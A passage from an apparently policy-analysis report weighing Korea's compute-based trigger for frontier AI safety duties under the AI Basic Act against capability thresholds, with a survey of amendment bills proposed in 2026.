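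### Has the law supplied the missing trigger?

A computing threshold has advantages over the triggers in the early frameworks. Developers can estimate how much computing a model will use before training begins, and they don't need skilled prompting to measure it. If Naver's rule had been a fixed number of operations, the company could not have argued over what counts as a sixfold rise in performance. And if the threshold is set by law, a company can't quietly withdraw it the way it could remove one from its own website.

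But computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of it. Eight months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, the Korean government still thought that no model in the world met its criteria for high-performance AI. A Korean company could therefore build a model as capable as Opus 4 without triggering the law's safety duties.

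The law's trigger for these companies is a very large training run. A mid-sized model that turns out to be good at biology or hacking wouldn't set it off, though that is the case most likely to matter for a company a year or two behind the frontier. A framework with a capability threshold, like G42's, would cover that case if the company ran the tests. Samsung's phone models are so small that they may never come near any of the computing thresholds, however useful they become.

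*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reported in November that New York had begun registering companies ahead of its own AI safety law, which takes effect in 2027. It also reported that Australia was working on mandatory risk assessments and incident reports.

Korean lawmakers have proposed changes that would fill some of the gap. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, they introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do, and to manage the risks of connecting agents to outside systems. This would address some of the risks that Naver left out when it dropped loss of control.

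The designation bill would come closest to a capability trigger, since the government could act on the danger a model poses instead of the size of its training run. Officials would need evidence of what the model can do, so they would have to test it themselves or get results from the developer. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that Korea's AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. An amendment is therefore the most likely way for Korea to add such a trigger.
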